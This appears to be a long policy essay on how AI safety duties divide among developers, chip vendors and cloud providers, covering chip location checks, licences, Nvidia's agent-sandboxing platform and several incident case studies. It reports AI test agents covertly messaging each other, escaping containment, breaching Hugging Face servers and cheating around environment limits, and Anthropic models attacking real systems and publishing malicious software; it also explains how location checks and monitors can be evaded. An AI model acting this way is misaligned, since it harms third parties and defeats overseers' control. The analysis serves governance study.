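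The difference can matter at a border. The nearest part of China is about 1,100 km from Tokyo. If a chip answers a Tokyo server in 10 ms and the signal went through fibre, the chip can't be in China. But the limit set by the speed of light is 1,500 km, which includes parts of north-eastern China. An answer in 6 ms reduces that limit to 900 km and rules China out whether or not the signal went through fibre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method, also uses Japan and China as its case study.

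Real networks are slower than these figures because cables take detours and routers need time to pass a message on. If these delays add 4 ms to a 10 ms trip, the limits grow to 1,400 km and 2,100 km. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. So a smuggler can't make a chip in Shanghai answer a landmark in Tokyo in 10 ms. But an honest operator in Osaka with a bad connection may be unable to prove that its chips are in Japan. More landmarks help, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

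The measurement proves that whatever holds the key is nearby, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Osaka to answer the signals while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the GPUs it had measured before, but the tests were small and didn't involve smugglers trying to fool it.

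In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to verify a chip's location. They found that delay measurement and physical inspection were the two best methods, that delay measurement was more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. The combination is attractive because the two methods have different weaknesses. A replica server might fool an inspector, but without a key it can't answer the landmark. A small computer with a stolen key can answer the landmark, but an inspector would see that it isn't a rack of GPUs. A smuggler could put stolen keys into convincing replicas, but that would take much more work than either trick alone.

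Critics doubt that location checks would hinder smugglers much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that law-abiding companies would bear the cost, while existing networks would go on hiding end users and reselling chips through third countries. But a location check is good at detecting resale through a third country, because it examines the chip rather than the paperwork. The critics' case is stronger for chips that never respond to the check.

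Smugglers can keep a chip offline. That is suspicious, but chips also stop responding when they are broken, in storage or being repaired, so an inspector has to find out the reason. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the method detects a chip in the wrong place only after it has arrived, and can't disconnect it. The method's main use is therefore to identify the buyer responsible, so that the vendor can refuse the next order and prosecutors can act. This is much more useful against a company that wants to keep buying for years than against a shell company that will disappear after one shipment.

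### A chip that needs a licence to run

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences for advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The details are still open.

An authority signs a licence, a short digital file that names one chip and an expiry date. Before starting work, the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its hardware and compares the expiry date with a clock that its owner can't reset. It runs only if the licence is valid. The owner has to obtain a new licence before the old one expires, and the authority can refuse to issue one if the chip has failed a location check. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if it had never gone online.

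This would make diversion much less profitable. But it would work fully only for chips designed with the check, not for the many advanced chips already in use. It would also depend on how well the chip resisted tampering by an expert with a laboratory and plenty of time.

### The argument about shut-off switches

In August 2025, Nvidia argued against controls of this kind in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said that a built-in way to disable a GPU is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will try to use. GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a successful attack could be disastrous. Nvidia also warned that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

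Nvidia's main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993, keeping a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and users distrusted it because the government had access. Nvidia does not object to a phone's remote-wipe function, because the owner chooses and controls it. It compares a shut-off switch in a GPU to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

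Supporters of hardware controls reply, in part, that Nvidia is attacking something they don't propose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location verification would use the attestation already built into modern GPUs and need only a software update. It adds that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This is a good answer about location, because a system that only measures where a chip is can't turn it off. It is less reassuring about security in general, because new software can have flaws even if the hardware doesn't change, as the exposed monitoring tool showed.

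Other supporters offer buyers something in return. Under rebuilding.tech's proposal, the Commerce Department would allow additional exports of chips certified as "High Security", so a foreign customer who accepted the controls could buy more. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too".

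Neither reply fully answers Nvidia's case against Foster's licences, which would stop chips from working. How dangerous they would be depends on the design. If an outsider can send a command that disables a chip immediately, an attacker who steals the signing key can disable thousands of chips simultaneously, and Nvidia's warning applies in full. An expiring licence is safer. Suppose each one lasts 90 days and owners renew every 30. An attacker who shut down the licensing service would have to keep it down for at least 60 days before any chip stopped. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers, which would defeat the system but wouldn't disable a hospital's chips. The hospital might not need a licence at all, because Foster's proposal concerns advanced processors rather than every GPU.

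Engineering helps less with the loss of trust. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia firmly denies. With a licence, customers would be right to suspect that Washington could stop their chips, since that is the licence's purpose. A bank in Brazil might reasonably prefer a slower processor that no foreign government can turn off. Legislators have to weigh this loss of trust against the benefit of stopping diverted chips, and their judgment will depend on how dangerous they think those chips are.

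### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia took a smaller step in December 2025, when it announced the monitoring service now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data on each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The customer can use the service to find failing or idle chips. Nvidia described the service as optional and said the program could read data but not change a chip's settings. The service is free, and the program's code is open for inspection.

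The service can also check a chip's identity by attestation and estimate its location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. So Nvidia, which opposes shut-off switches, has built most of what a location check needs, and its representatives reportedly told Foster in private that they could meet a requirement for one.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. They must supply the data for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. For the neoclouds, the service is no longer the kind of voluntary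 feature Nvidia defended in 2025, though it still can't disable anything.

The new duty is narrower than it may sound. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is roughly the number OpenAI used to train one model, GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips the overseas neoclouds have, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them the service covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply. The obvious penalty would be to refuse them further sales.

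### The Open Agent Safety Platform

In September 2026 Nvidia moved into an area that Huang usually assigns to the labs. Its Open Agent Safety Platform restrains AI agents while they work. The platform is for anyone who runs agents, such as a bank whose agent answers customers or a lab testing a new model.

The software part, OpenShell, puts each agent in a sandbox and forbids everything the operator hasn't allowed. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks each request to the outside world. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read data through a service without letting it change anything there. The bank's agent could look up a balance but not transfer money. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and adds them only to requests it has approved, so the agent has no password to leak.

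The hardware part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor called BlueField-4. An agent repeatedly asks a model what to do next, and in Nvidia's design those requests can reach the model only through BlueField-4. According to Nvidia's technical account (2026), Sentry decrypts the traffic, checks it against the operator's rules and examines the memory in which the agent is running. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds. Even an agent that has taken over its server can't easily switch Sentry off, because Sentry doesn't run on that server's main processor.

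Nvidia compares this to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating every page instead of relying on web developers to behave well. The comparison works for an agent that tries to reach a system it shouldn't, but less well for one that does harm with the permissions it has, such as an agent with e-mail access that sends a customer false information. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* makes the same point when it describes Sentry as enforcing predetermined boundaries and not as a universal off switch. The operator still has to choose those boundaries.

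*What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix*, an earlier piece from the security company Trend Micro, objected that OpenShell isolated each agent but didn't inspect what agents told one another through MCP, a common standard for connecting them to tools. One compromised agent could therefore mislead the rest. Nvidia now says the supervisor checks MCP requests where the operator has set this up, which answers part of the objection. But a rule about which requests an agent may make still won't detect false information in a permitted message.

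Customers can adopt as much of the platform as they like. OpenShell is free, and developers can extend it to processors from Arm and Intel. Sentry is optional and needs Nvidia's hardware, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) report. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform. It can do a lot about agents that exceed their instructions, but little about misuse by the person in charge of the agent, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model to break into other people's computers will not install the software.

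### What the cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they rent and for how long. A vendor usually can't see this after the sale, and a developer knows it only about itself. The provider can therefore notice a large training run by an unknown company.

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's Hopper generation. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6, or about 10^25 operations, which is the threshold in Amodei's proposal of June 2026. The provider could report the customer to a regulator without reading any of the customer's data, although it might have to ask whether the customer was training a language model or simulating the climate.

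*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud providers could secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against those who break them. A provider's greatest advantage over a chip vendor is in enforcement. Nvidia can't turn off a chip it has sold, but the company that rents the chip out can close a customer's account without needing an off switch in the hardware. If it makes a mistake, it can restore the account the same day.

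The provider is also the only one of the three well placed to deal with remote access. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of an operator that rents a server abroad to an authorised customer and later lets somebody else use it. The server never moves, so location checks find nothing wrong, even though export rules might forbid the new user to buy the chip. By February 2026, members of Congress were increasingly interested in restricting such access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A provider that checks its customers' identities can detect the change of user, unless the customer sublets in secret or the provider is dishonest.

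Three things limit what a cloud provider can do. A developer can divide its work among several providers, so that none of them sees all of it. The largest labs may use data centres that belong to their own company, as Google does, which leaves no independent provider to notice anything. And encrypted computation hides the customer's data, including model weights, from the provider. The provider can still see the bill and the number of chips, but it can't examine the model. Legislators who want cloud providers both to protect the labs' secrets and to inspect their models will have to decide which matters more.

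The table sets the main means against the four hazards, with misuse divided according to whether the developer has kept the weights.

| Hazard | Developer | Chip vendor | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts against its developer's intent | Training, testing, containment and withdrawal; may miss rare faults | Can sell tools such as Sentry, which enforce the operator's rules where the operator installs them | Can isolate machines or close an account, but usually learns of the problem late |
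| Misuse, closed model | Can screen requests and ban users; attackers may disguise or divide their plans | Can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones | Sees how much computing a tenant uses, but rarely its purpose |
| Misuse, open-weight model | Only training and testing before publication | Can refuse a known offender new chips | Can close the account of an offender who rents; has no power over one who owns the hardware |
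| Theft of weights | Access limits, encryption and slow exits; vulnerable to insiders | Encrypted computation with attestation, which keeps out the data-centre operator but not the developer's own staff | Guards the building and the network |
| Diversion of chips | Almost none, unless it resells or sublets chips | Vetting, refusal and location checks, which detect diversion afterwards; licences might stop diverted chips from running | Can check who rents its chips, including from abroad |

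## Dividing the responsibility, with worked cases

When several companies can act against the same hazard, making all of them do everything they can is expensive and may add little safety. Five tests for choosing among them come up repeatedly in the dispute, though people seldom name them: who had control, who knew, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, who profits and who can pay.

### What each test is for

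A company has control over a harm if it could act to make the harm less likely or less severe. Control comes first because giving a company a duty it cannot carry out protects nobody. Some companies have more control than others. For example, OpenAI can stop one of its own tests in minutes, while Nvidia can only refuse the next order.

What a company knew matters mostly for blame, but the test also has to include what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid blame by never investigating.

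The idea of looking at cost comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should be just and should also minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to put the burden on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not it did anything wrong. That cost includes whatever people give up, such as a sale or an early launch. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed looking for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. This matters for chips because a vendor may have a low-cost precaution, such as refusing a sale, but not know when to use it.

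Profit matters in assigning responsibility because it seems unfair for a company to keep the gains from a risky activity while strangers bear the losses. A company in that position will also do too much of the activity. But profit is a poor guide to who should take precautions, because TSMC and electricity companies also profit from AI and can't make a model behave better.

Ability to pay matters to victims, who get nothing from a bankrupt company. It also affects how careful a company is.

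The tests often conflict. Nvidia's market value was still about $4 trillion in mid-November 2026, according to Observer, so Nvidia could pay for almost any accident, but it could not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face. Much of this conflict disappears if we specify what we mean by "responsible". Control and cost mainly determine who has the duty to prevent a harm, knowledge determines who deserves blame, and profit and ability to pay bear on who should compensate the victims. These questions overlap, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them.

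A harm may also have so many contributors that nobody seems responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh add that each company in a chain can see only a short way along it, a limit they call the accountability horizon. Engineers may not look even that far. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems and found that many took ethical problems seriously but thought somebody earlier or later in the chain was responsible for them.

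### Choosing precautions by their total cost

A simple model, which economists call joint care, makes the test of cost more precise. Each possible set of precautions has a price, and leaves some probability of an accident. We choose the set with the lowest total:

total cost = cost of precautions + (probability of accident × loss)

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The developer can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $40 million a year on better containment. The vendor can cut it to 1.5% by spending $60 million on safety features in its hardware. If both act, the chance falls to 0.4%.

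| Who takes precautions | Precautions ($ million) | Chance of accident | Expected loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Developer | 40 | 0.5% | 50 | 90 |
| Vendor | 60 | 1.5% | 150 | 210 |
| Both | 100 | 0.4% | 40 | 140 |

The developer should act alone. The vendor acting alone is slightly worse than nobody acting, because it spends $60 million to save $50 million. Once the developer has acted, the vendor's $60 million saves only another $10 million. A law requiring both precautions would make accidents rarer but waste $50 million a year that could prevent more harm elsewhere.

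Now suppose the buyer is a rogue, such as a front company for a criminal group, and will take no precautions whatever the law says. The vendor can spend its $60 million on vetting buyers and checking where chips go, which cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.8%. The money does more good here because refusing chips to a rogue may end its project, whereas a hardware feature adds little to a careful lab's own containment. The vendor's spending and the remaining expected harm total 60 + 80 = $140 million, against $200 million if nobody acts, so the duty moves to the vendor. The rogue could still prevent the accident for less, but giving it the duty would be useless because it would not comply.

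The answer also depends on how large the accident might be. The next table returns to the ordinary developer and changes only the loss.

| Loss from an accident | Nobody ($ million) | Developer ($ million) | Vendor ($ million) | Both ($ million) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 | 45 | 75 | 104 | Nobody |
| $10 billion | 200 | 90 | 210 | 140 | Developer |
| $100 billion | 2,000 | 540 | 1,560 | 500 | Both |

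With these figures, the developer's precaution is worth taking if the loss would exceed about $2.7 billion, and adding the vendor's is worthwhile above $60 billion. Who should keep AI safe therefore depends partly on how dangerous it is. Someone who shares Huang's view that catastrophe is very unlikely can consistently leave safety to the labs, while someone who expects a botnet to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which Amodei thinks is possible, has a reason to ask more of chip vendors too, and not only about exports.

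Ability to pay also matters in this model. If the developer in the $10 billion accident example owns only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution lowers its expected bill from $20 million to $5 million. A developer motivated only by money wouldn't spend $40 million to save $15 million, even though the precaution would save society $110 million overall. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A government could require the precaution, make the developer buy insurance, or make a rich vendor pay for accidents. In the last case, the vendor would do best to make the precaution a condition of sale, if it could check that the developer had complied.

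Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of such an accident is 2% or 0.02%, and dollars are a poor measure of deaths. The model still helps show which facts a disagreement depends on. Rough cost comparisons are enough for the cases that follow.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI could have prevented the July attack more easily than anyone else, and it had several warnings. In May, during training, agents that were meant to be kept apart began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month, but the leaders of the July security response did not know how significant the messages were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same message system, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios'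 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect the problem until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

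OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Calling this hindsight is a little generous to the company, because its staff had those signals at the time. Security teams get many false alarms, so one wrong decision on 27 June would be easy to excuse. It is harder to excuse an organisation where one team saw test agents on the internet in May and the people responsible for containment still did not understand what this meant in July, which is the problem of many hands inside a single company.

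The precautions would have been minor compared with the harm. OpenAI could have paused the tests in June until it understood the alert, and it could have given the agents a way to stop. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating by getting around the limits of their environment, which nobody outside the company could have corrected.

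Hugging Face had a duty to protect its own servers, and the agents got in through flaws in its software and through login details that its users had left exposed. But finding every unknown flaw in a large platform takes far more work than pausing one test, and neither Hugging Face nor a chip vendor had any warning that the test was under way. OpenAI therefore had the primary duty and deserves most of the blame.

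### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a group of records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

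All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company, which TechSpot identifies as Irregular. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

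Either company could easily have prevented this by checking, before each exercise, whether the test machine could reach the internet. Irregular built the exercises, so it was probably the least-cost avoider of the open connection. But Anthropic had chosen Irregular, supplied models without their usual safeguards and kept the records of what the models did. Only Anthropic could change how the models behaved once they were online. It therefore had the primary duty, and hiring a contractor did not transfer that duty. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it now sets requirements for outside testers to meet before they run such models.

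Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents but left this fault in the models undiscovered.

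Anthropic knew less than OpenAI before the harm, but largely because it had not looked. The January incident went unnoticed in its own records for about seven months. Anthropic's later searches were thorough, but the delay counts against it under the knowledge test because it could have searched the records all along.

Responsibility for a fifth incident divides differently. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute therefore had more control over this incident than Irregular had over the other four, where nobody had meant to open the connection. Anthropic was still responsible for how the model used that access.

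### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case concerns diversion, over which a chip vendor has much more control, but nobody has yet proved that diversion took place. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited in a study of chip smuggling by the research group C4ADS (2026). American authorities have investigated since 2024 whether it sent some of those chips on to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but the joint official statement described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* announced no charges against the company.

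Some of the evidence against Megaspeed is weaker than it sounds. Huang told the Senate on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he was speaking of smuggling in general, not Megaspeed in particular. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, to Hong Kong and China through other countries, but its only finding about Megaspeed is that the owners "may have ties" to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement at the same hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That is an accusation, and prosecutors would still have to show that particular chips got there.

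If diversion happened, the people who arranged it deserve most of the blame. They are also the rogue buyer of the model, so the practical question is what everybody else should have done.

Nvidia had some warning about Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. A vendor that dropped every customer under suspicion would harm innocent ones, but Nvidia could have held back new shipments until its inspectors had opened every box. That would have cost very little compared with the billions of dollars Megaspeed was spending on chips.

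It is also unclear how complete the ban was. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had let it send parts and replacement components. At 72 chips to a rack, the imports would fill more than 240 racks, a large number for replacements. They don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because the chips may have come from server makers or other intermediaries. They also don't prove diversion to China, because the chips may have stayed in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a similar New York Times report that large shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary continued for eight months.

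Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If so, Nvidia could not have confirmed that every chip was where it should be, because it didn't know how many to look for. Huang nevertheless said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion". He may have believed it, but an incomplete search was weak evidence for it.

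Nvidia says it asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. That would be a partial defence, because the government could investigate in ways that Nvidia could not. But it is an odd reason for keeping a customer when Nvidia had already banned sales to it. Perhaps Nvidia was asking about repairs, or about Megaspeed's status as an official Nvidia cloud partner, which it still had in November 2026.

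The Commerce Department could have acted much sooner. Companies on its Entity List need official permission to receive American exports, so a listing binds every supplier, while Nvidia's ban binds only Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce listed the company on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Both criticisms can be right, because Commerce's delay does not excuse poor vetting by Nvidia.

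Nobody at Nvidia seems to have taken responsibility for export compliance. Representative Gregory Meeks said after two closed-door interviews that Huang had named the general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person in charge of it, and that Teter had said it wasn't really him, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Huang also had an affair with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Huang says he gave her no confidential information. Whether or not that suspicion is correct, Huang should have told the board about his private tie to a large customer, and he admits that he didn't.

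Nvidia has since created a board committee on export controls and the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He gives the labs a broader duty, since he expects them to hold back an unsafe product even when no rule forbids its release. When Nvidia banned Megaspeed in 2025, it went further than full compliance required, because Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List.

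On the public evidence, Nvidia failed in its duty to check Megaspeed, a very large customer, promptly and thoroughly. It had that duty even if Megaspeed smuggled no chips. Whether Nvidia shares the blame for any diversion depends on what the investigation finds.

### A flaw that only the vendor could repair

In September 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Cloud providers use this software to let several customers' programs share a server's GPUs while running in separate containers. An attacker who rented space on such a server could escape their container, take over the machine and read other customers' data, which might include model weights. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected about a third of cloud environments.

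Nvidia was clearly the least-cost avoider. It wrote the software and could fix it once for everyone, whereas thousands of customers would each have had to find the flaw and work around it. Nothing suggests that Nvidia knew of the flaw before Wiz reported it, and all complex software has flaws, so Nvidia deserves little blame for the flaw itself. It released a fix within a month, but researchers found that attackers could get past it, and Nvidia had to issue another in February 2025. The incomplete fix is easier to criticise, because by then Nvidia knew where the flaw was.

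Once a working fix existed, the main duty passed to the cloud providers, since only they could install it on their servers. A developer with valuable weights could also pay more to rent machines it didn't share with other customers. So even when the flaw is in the vendor's own product, responsibility can shift within a few months as different companies learn of the danger and become able to act.

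### How far a vendor should police its customers

Huang's usual objection to a wider duty is that Nvidia can't police its customers. He is largely right about how they use the chips, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates, and partly right about where the chips go. Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell and Super Micro to build servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025). Each extra sale makes the final owner harder to identify.

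But a vendor can put pressure on the companies it deals with directly. Fortune relays a report that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in South-East Asia still had their servers. Megaspeed was also an official partner, rather than an unknown buyer at the far end of a chain. The duty can also depend on the size of the order. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth about $270,000 each on average, and inspecting every sale of that size would cost a great deal for each diverted chip found. Inspections are easier to justify for a customer that imports billions of dollars' worth.

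The best place for a control is a point in the supply chain where there are few companies and they still have enough information to use it. For the ownership of chips, that is usually the vendor or the cloud provider, and for the behaviour of a model it is the developer. Some people conclude from Nvidia's dominance that controls belong with chip designers. Thousands of organisations might misuse advanced chips but only a few companies design them, so this seems efficient. But if the number of companies were all that mattered, the controls would belong further up the chain, with TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and its competitors, or with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Both know even less than Nvidia about who ends up with a chip.

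A duty on Nvidia alone would also send rogue buyers to AMD or another seller, so the same rule should bind every vendor of comparable chips. The labs' argument that slowing down alone achieves little is similar, and so is the answer to it.

Sharing a duty among vendors, server makers, cloud providers and officials also risks each waiting for the others to act. The American government waited 17 months after Nvidia's ban, while Nvidia says it relied partly on the government's answer. Nobody in the chain can see enough to carry out the whole duty alone, so the rules should name one party that must act first and say exactly when the next must step in. For example, a vendor that learns of an official investigation into a large customer might have 30 days to inspect the chips or suspend sales. If the customer obstructed the inspection, the vendor would have to tell the Commerce Department, which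 would then have 90 days to list the customer or explain why not. These deadlines are only illustrations, but rules like these would make it easy to see who had failed to act.

The most serious danger of vendor policing is the power it gives the vendor. Nvidia trains its own models, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. If it could withhold chips from any lab it considered unsafe, it could hurt a competitor of its own models or of a company it partly owns, and claim to be protecting the public. Even an honest refusal could ruin a small lab. Customers may not hear of a decision. Teter told lawmakers that Nvidia had decided in October 2025 to block sales and that he may not have informed its customers in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

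A vendor's discretion to refuse customers should be narrow. It should be able to refuse them on grounds it has published, such as obstructing an inspection or secretly reselling chips, and it should have to give its reasons to the customer and to an authority that can overrule it. When the complaint is that a lab's models are unsafe, a regulator should normally decide and the vendor should carry out the decision. But if the vendor has clear evidence that a customer is about to do serious harm, it should stop supplying that customer at once and justify the decision to the regulator within days.

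## What the law assigns to each

No American or European law makes one company responsible for all of AI safety. Some statutes require developers to assess and disclose the risks of their models, export rules limit whom chip vendors may supply, and the general law of accidents applies to both. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Huang thinks existing law and market forces are enough. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang said at King Charles's meeting on AI in September that if lawmakers regulate anything, they should regulate products.

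A law can require precautions before an accident or make somebody pay after one. Huang relies mostly on payment after accidents, so his claim holds only if companies expect to pay enough, and often enough, that they take precautions no rule requires.

### What developers must already do

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all contain duties for developers of the most capable models.

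| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
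| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the EU Act, these developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, and secure the weights and the machines that hold them. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The fines are small for companies of this size. California's largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of the estimated cost of training GPT-6 Astra.

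The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to fit under these laws because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was slight. SB 53 requires developers to report a short list of incidents: loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last could cover the July attack, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived anybody. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about the best-known containment failure so far. In Europe, the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but under the European Commission's guidance, a developer's duties last through the model's whole life, including training. No court has decided how the two fit together.

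None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, although the Commission can demand that a developer withdraw one from the European market.

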